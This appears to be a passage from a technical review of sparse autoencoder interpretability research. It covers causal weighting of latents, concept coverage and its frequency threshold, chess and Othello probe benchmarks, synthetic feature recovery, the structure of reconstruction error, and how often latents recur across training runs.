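Weighting latents by activation seems to lower interpretability a little, but choosing them by causal effect raised it considerably in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Crowdworkers rated the 30 latents with the largest effects on a task 9.5 to 28.7 points higher than random ones. In the formula, those 30 latents had a weight of 1 and all others had a weight of 0.

The two results are compatible, because a latent can account for a lot of activation without affecting a particular choice between tokens. A dense latent that tracks position in a sentence may raise the scores of "is" and "are" equally, so it would have little effect on a test that compares those scores. A rarer latent for plural subjects would have a large effect on the same test. The higher ratings may therefore apply only to narrow tasks. On ordinary text, where the model assigns scores to all possible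 tokens, weighting by effect could favor a very different set of latents.

A feature's causal weight also depends on which output is measured. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removing one pair of nullspace latents made the model's predictions more certain. Holding fixed the step that rescales the residual stream just before the output removed much of this effect. The pair would therefore get a low weight if only the tokens a latent directly promotes were counted, but a higher one if the whole output distribution were.

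Using their attribution estimate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that effects were spread more evenly across active latents when more latents were active, especially in TopK dictionaries. This suggests that a causally weighted rate would depend on fewer latents in a sparser dictionary, but they did not combine the weights with interpretability ratings.

#### Matches that never fire

A latent can seem to match a concept perfectly yet never fire when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a tiny artificial model with 32 known features but only eight dimensions, which represented 22 of the features well. For each of the 22, Bal found the SAE latent with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, then presented the feature alone. If the latent never fired, Bal called the match causally inert.

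In a good SAE, all 22 features had a match with a similarity of at least 0.90, but two of the matches were inert. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 best matches (77%) were inert in the first run. The abstract describes this 77% as a share of features that passed the similarity test, but only about 11% of features passed it in that SAE, so most of the 17 must have failed it. In a repeat run with stricter control of the computation, 18 features passed and three of their matches (17%) were inert.

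The two inert matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. In each case, the model had stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for both. One such latent fired on every sample of the first feature, and removing it changed that feature's output 535 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average. It never fired for the second feature, because that would have required a negative activation. When Bal made the activation negative, the second feature's output rose 310 times as much as the others changed.

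"Inert" therefore describes a match between a concept and a latent. A latent with an inert match can still have an effect, so its causal weight shouldn't be set to zero. The example also shows that ablation and steering can give opposite answers, because the latent would be useless for detecting the second feature but effective for producing it.

Bal then tested 83 handwritten concepts on a public dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a match with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those was inert. The 95% Wilson interval for one out of seven is 3% to 51%, so the true share of inert matches remains very uncertain. The effects were also much less specific than in the artificial model. Removing a matched latent typically changed the scores of its own concept's tokens only 1.6 times as much as the scores of other concepts' tokens. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts,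 including astronomy, cryptography and law, so some of the matches were probably poor.

None of these studies reports a pass rate for a random sample weighted by causal effect. Calculating one would require a sample that favors latents with larger effects, an interpretability rating for each sampled latent, and average ablation effects measured on ordinary text.

### Choosing a weight

Counting each latent once suits someone who is browsing a dictionary or deciding whether a wider one contains more useful latents. Someone who plans to read the labels of the latents active on a prompt needs the frequency-weighted rate, because it estimates what fraction of those labels will make sense. If they will look only at the strongest latents, activation share is a better weight.

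The share of surface features may also depend on how features are weighted. In the layer-21 census, which counted each latent once, 17.2% of latents were abstract. Latents for commas and common words fire very often, so weighting by frequency could lower the abstract share. But latents for rare names and technical terms are also surface features, and they fire so seldom that weighting would almost remove them, which could raise the abstract share. Combining the census grades with firing frequencies would show which effect is larger.

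Weighting latents by variance explained is the natural way to measure how much of the reconstruction people can interpret, provided researchers state how they divide the explained variance among overlapping latents. Even if people could interpret 100% of the reconstruction, the reconstruction error would remain unexplained. To explain why the model gave a particular answer, researchers need ablation or attribution on that prompt, because an average over all text would give little weight to a latent that matters only there.

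None of the average weights suits a search for rare dangers. A latent for requests to build a weapon might fire on one token in ten million, so its weight would be close to zero under all of them. A dictionary could then have a weighted rate of 99% even with that latent mislabeled. A researcher looking for such latents should weight them by how much harm mislabeling them could do, or individually test the few that matter.

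## How much of the model a dictionary captures

The rates so far, weighted or not, describe only the latents a dictionary has, so they cannot be used to find concepts that have no latent. Researchers have looked for these missing concepts by checking dictionaries against lists of known concepts, studying what the reconstruction leaves out, and retraining dictionaries to see whether the same latents reappear.

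### Looking up known concepts

Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, even in their largest dictionary, although Claude could name dozens of streets in many of them. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase about it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and had Claude label the five latents most active on the last token. A person then decided whether any label singled out the concept. A label about physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one about physicists, "especially" Feynman, would barely pass.

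This search can overlook latents. A borough's latent would count as missing if it ranked sixth, fired earlier in the phrase or had a vague label. So the true share of boroughs with a latent is probably somewhat above 60%, though search errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Rarity explains much of it. Templeton and colleagues also searched for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements that people mention often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In each of the three Claude dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below

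$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of alive latents}}$$

The largest dictionary has about 12 million alive latents, so its threshold is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens, like the invented weapon requests in the last section, would have only about an even chance of getting its own latent. A researcher would need about a billion alive latents for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

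The rule is convincing because the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide once frequency is multiplied by the number of alive latents. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary covers roughly the *N* most common concepts, its threshold should be proportional to 1/*N*.

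However, they tested only concepts with a single unambiguous name, and even then a search for the metal "lead" also found the verb. An abstract relation such as giving up a plan after an obstacle has no single name to count, so it may not follow the same rule. It is also unclear whether coverage depends on a concept's frequency in Claude's training text or in the SAE's, because the two were very similar. If it depends on the SAE's, researchers could improve coverage of a subject by training the SAE on more text about it.

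Several latents may together identify a concept that has no latent of its own, as in the earlier New York City example. But such a combination may be weak evidence that the dictionary captures the concept, because with millions of latents to choose from, some combination will fit almost any concept. A person reading the labels one at a time would probably not recognize the concept from them.

### Chess and Othello

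Board games let researchers measure both kinds of coverage, because they can list every fact about the position of the pieces. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each of two small language models. One model was trained only on records of chess games and the other only on records of Othello games. Neither was shown the board, but the chess model made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

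The chess list has 768 facts, one for each type and color of piece on each square, such as "there is a knight on f3". The coverage score finds the best single latent for each fact *g* and averages their F1 scores:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i}\, F_1(i, g)$$

The second score, board reconstruction, can combine several latents to predict a fact. The researchers first used 1,000 games to find every latent that was at least 95% specific to a fact. On 1,000 new games, they predicted that the fact was true whenever any of its latents fired. The table gives each method's best scores.

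| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on labeled boards. Their scores show that the activations contain nearly all the facts, but not that the model uses every one.

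The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 is consistent with facts often being split across several latents. Suppose five latents each fire on a different fifth of the boards with a knight on f3, and on no other boards. Each has an F1 score of only 0.33, but together they detect the knight perfectly. Coverage by single latents would look poor although no information was missing. The combined latents still did worse than the probes, especially in chess, so some of the information was missing or present only in less specific latents.

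These scores also clearly separate the trained models from the random ones, which autointerp scores failed to do. But Karvonen and colleagues had to choose the list, and writing one for ordinary language would be much harder. A dictionary that covers every piece on the board could still lack what the model represents about strategy.

### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers know every feature in synthetic data because they put it there. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 features were active at a time, but some were active thousands of times as often as others. The team trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, then compared each true feature with the most similar latent.

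All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance alone therefore would not distinguish the TopK dictionary from the other three.

The 9% figure counts every feature equally, however often it fires. If the recovered features were exactly the most common 9%, they would account for about 59% of all firings, because some features fire far more often than others. By the same calculation, TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. Even the weaker dictionaries would then have a latent for more than half of the features active on a typical sample, though they would be useless for finding a rare feature.

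The setup also crowds many features into few dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features at strength 1 would produce a false signal of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 along the direction of an absent one. With almost 3,200 absent features, dozens would look as strong as the active ones. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 160 active features would produce a false signal of only about 0.26. More realistic data could therefore be easier in this respect, although Korznikov and colleagues expect it to be harder because real features are correlated.

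But crowding can't be the whole explanation. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents. However, they found that TopK had no similar advantage over partly random dictionaries on a real language model, so the result is a poor reason to prefer TopK in practice.

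Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger synthetic datasets for *SynthSAEBench*, in which features are correlated and some occur only when a more general one does. Good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents there either. The clearest case was Matching Pursuit, an encoder that picks latents one at a time to fit the remaining error. It improved reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between features, without learning the true features.

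### What reconstruction figures measure

Researchers usually judge how much of a real model a dictionary covers by how well its reconstruction can replace the original activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides. The three Claude dictionaries of 2024 each explained at least 65% of the variance. Neither figure measures the share of the model that a dictionary captures.

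Loss recovered compares three values of the model's prediction loss: *H*₀ with the activations set to zero, *H*\* with the SAE's reconstruction, and *H* with the original activations:

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H}$$

The score depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.4, so the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability. That increase gives a score of 95% if zeroing the whole residual stream raises the loss to 10, but 20% if zeroing a single MLP layer raises it only to 2.5. The 79% for an MLP layer therefore can't be compared with a figure for a residual stream.

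Both measures are also averages over all tokens. If losing a rare concept raised the loss by 5 on the one token in ten million where it mattered, the average would rise by 0.0000005. Both measures include the contributions of latents that nobody can interpret. In the board-game study, doubling the number of latents improved coverage and board reconstruction, but loss recovered and L0 did not reflect the improvement.

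The size of the reconstruction error also doesn't determine how much harm it does. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes earlier work by Wes Gurnee, who found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random errors of the same size. Later studies found that this difference disappeared when the random errors were replaced with more realistic ones that pointed from one real activation toward another.

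### The structure of the error

If a dictionary simply lacked latents for some directions, its error would be whatever part of the activation lay along them. That part is a linear function of the activation, so a linear formula could predict it. Engels and colleagues tested this on public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the activation *x*, which divides the error into two parts:

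$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{n(x)}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary, and often for about half. The size of the error alone was easier to predict, and the activation explained 70% to 95% of its variation. Wider dictionaries made most of their large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones.

Widening a dictionary seems to reduce mainly the linear part of the error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, though it fell somewhat in other layers. If this continued at larger sizes, adding latents would never remove the nonlinear part. Gao and colleagues had earlier found a similar lower limit when they fitted a curve to reconstruction error, and suggested that activations may contain something denser than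 sparse features.

To find out what the two parts contain, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. They conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer features left to learn. The results give some support to this conclusion, but the differences are small, and an SAE could find interpretable latents in both parts.

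The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions, since each part raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. If a dictionary explains 65% of the variance, some of the other 35% probably consists of ordinary features that a wider dictionary will find, but some of it may not break down into sparse features at all.

### Training the same dictionary again

Two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents if each finds a complete and unique list of the model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities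 were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% between two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Such figures depend on the rule for matching latents, which matters when comparing them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, reports both a strict count like this one and a looser "fraction paired", which requires only that a latent have some partner with a similarity above 0.7.

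These figures might suggest how many features there are to find. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what fraction of the next catch is marked. By the same method, if each Pythia dictionary were a random sample of 32,768 features and 42% of them appeared in both, the model would have 32,768 / 0.42 ≈ 78,000 features.

But this method assumes that every feature is equally likely to appear in a run. If each had a 42% chance, only about 1% of one dictionary's latents would be absent from eight others (0.58⁸). Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some latents evidently appear in nearly every run and others in almost none, so we can't estimate the total number of features from two runs.

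Latents found in only one run had lower autointerp scores on average, but many scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, although its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single training run misses a number of interpretable features. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

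#### Results from 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence more precisely with their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. In the main TopK setup, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The proportions varied with the encoder:

| Encoder | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
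|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Almost no latents were stable in dictionaries trained on a random version of GPT-2, although some still had high autointerp scores. Recurrence is therefore a useful control separate from autointerp scores.

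If an interpretable latent appears in one training run and not in another, the second dictionary has probably missed something. But finding the same latents in both runs doesn't show that either dictionary is complete, because both can miss the same concepts. The ReLU dictionaries had the most stable latents and the worst reconstruction. If Claude's largest dictionary were retrained many times, it would probably lack latents for the least-mentioned London boroughs every time.

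#### Less data, wider dictionaries

Recurrence also needs more training data than good reconstruction does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a full run of 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, training on 25 million tokens brought reconstruction close to that of the full run. The table shows how many BatchTopK latents had a match in the full run. The looser test requires only that a latent's encoder and decoder be paired with the same latent in the full run. The strict test is the one Paulo and Belrose used.

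| Training tokens | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Matched latents can respond to different things. In one matched pair of ReLU latents, the latent from the small run responded to the word "average" and the one from the full run to mathematical formatting. Even the strict figures may be too favorable, because the runs probably began with the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. Their main results also don't include a second run of 500 million tokens, which would have shown how far 29% is below the best achievable figure.

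Dictionaries of different widths shouldn't match completely, because a wider one splits some broad latents and adds new ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger Claude dictionaries but no equivalent among nearby latents in the smallest. A forum user compared the safety-related features shown in their report and found that only 7 of 22 from the smallest dictionary had a counterpart among those from the largest.

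This count reflects what the report displayed more than what the dictionaries contain. The report listed only some of the safety-related latents, so a feature could be present in the largest dictionary but missing from the list. Another reader offered to bet that a search would find some of the missing 15. A fair comparison would search the whole of the larger dictionary for each of the 22, which outsiders could not do.

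#### Unstable latents and stable subspaces

The best reply to the low recurrence figures is that a latent can disappear while the information it carried remains. Suppose two latents have the directions in the columns of *D* and the activations *z*. For any invertible matrix *A*:

$$Dz = (DA)(A^{-1}z)$$

A dictionary with the directions *DA* can therefore produce the same vector, as long as the new activations are not negative. The two new directions don't have to resemble the old ones, but both pairs lie in the same plane. Sparsity normally favors one choice because most values of *A* would make more latents active. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the only exact freedom in an SAE is in the order and scale of its latents, but that approximate freedom can remain within a group of latents that fire together.

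Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, even though the runs found similar subspaces for them.

GPT-2's unstable latents showed a milder version of this pattern. Their directions effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions among the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents in other runs nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did. But a random subspace with 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 460, would contain 60% of any vector's squared length on average, so some of the agreement between runs is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues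 acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

If the reply is right, a single dictionary misses less information than low recurrence suggests, but that doesn't justify labeling individual latents. Korznikov and colleagues point out that researchers label, steer and remove latents one at a time, which makes little sense if only groups of latents have stable meanings. They also found that classifiers using the best five latents did only 3% to 8% better with fully trained dictionaries than with partly random ones, so a claim that latents work as a group needs its own evidence. A researcher could reasonably use a stable subspace to show that the model represents something about legal citations, but would need more than one run before treating a latent for country names in Supreme Court cases as one of the model's own units.
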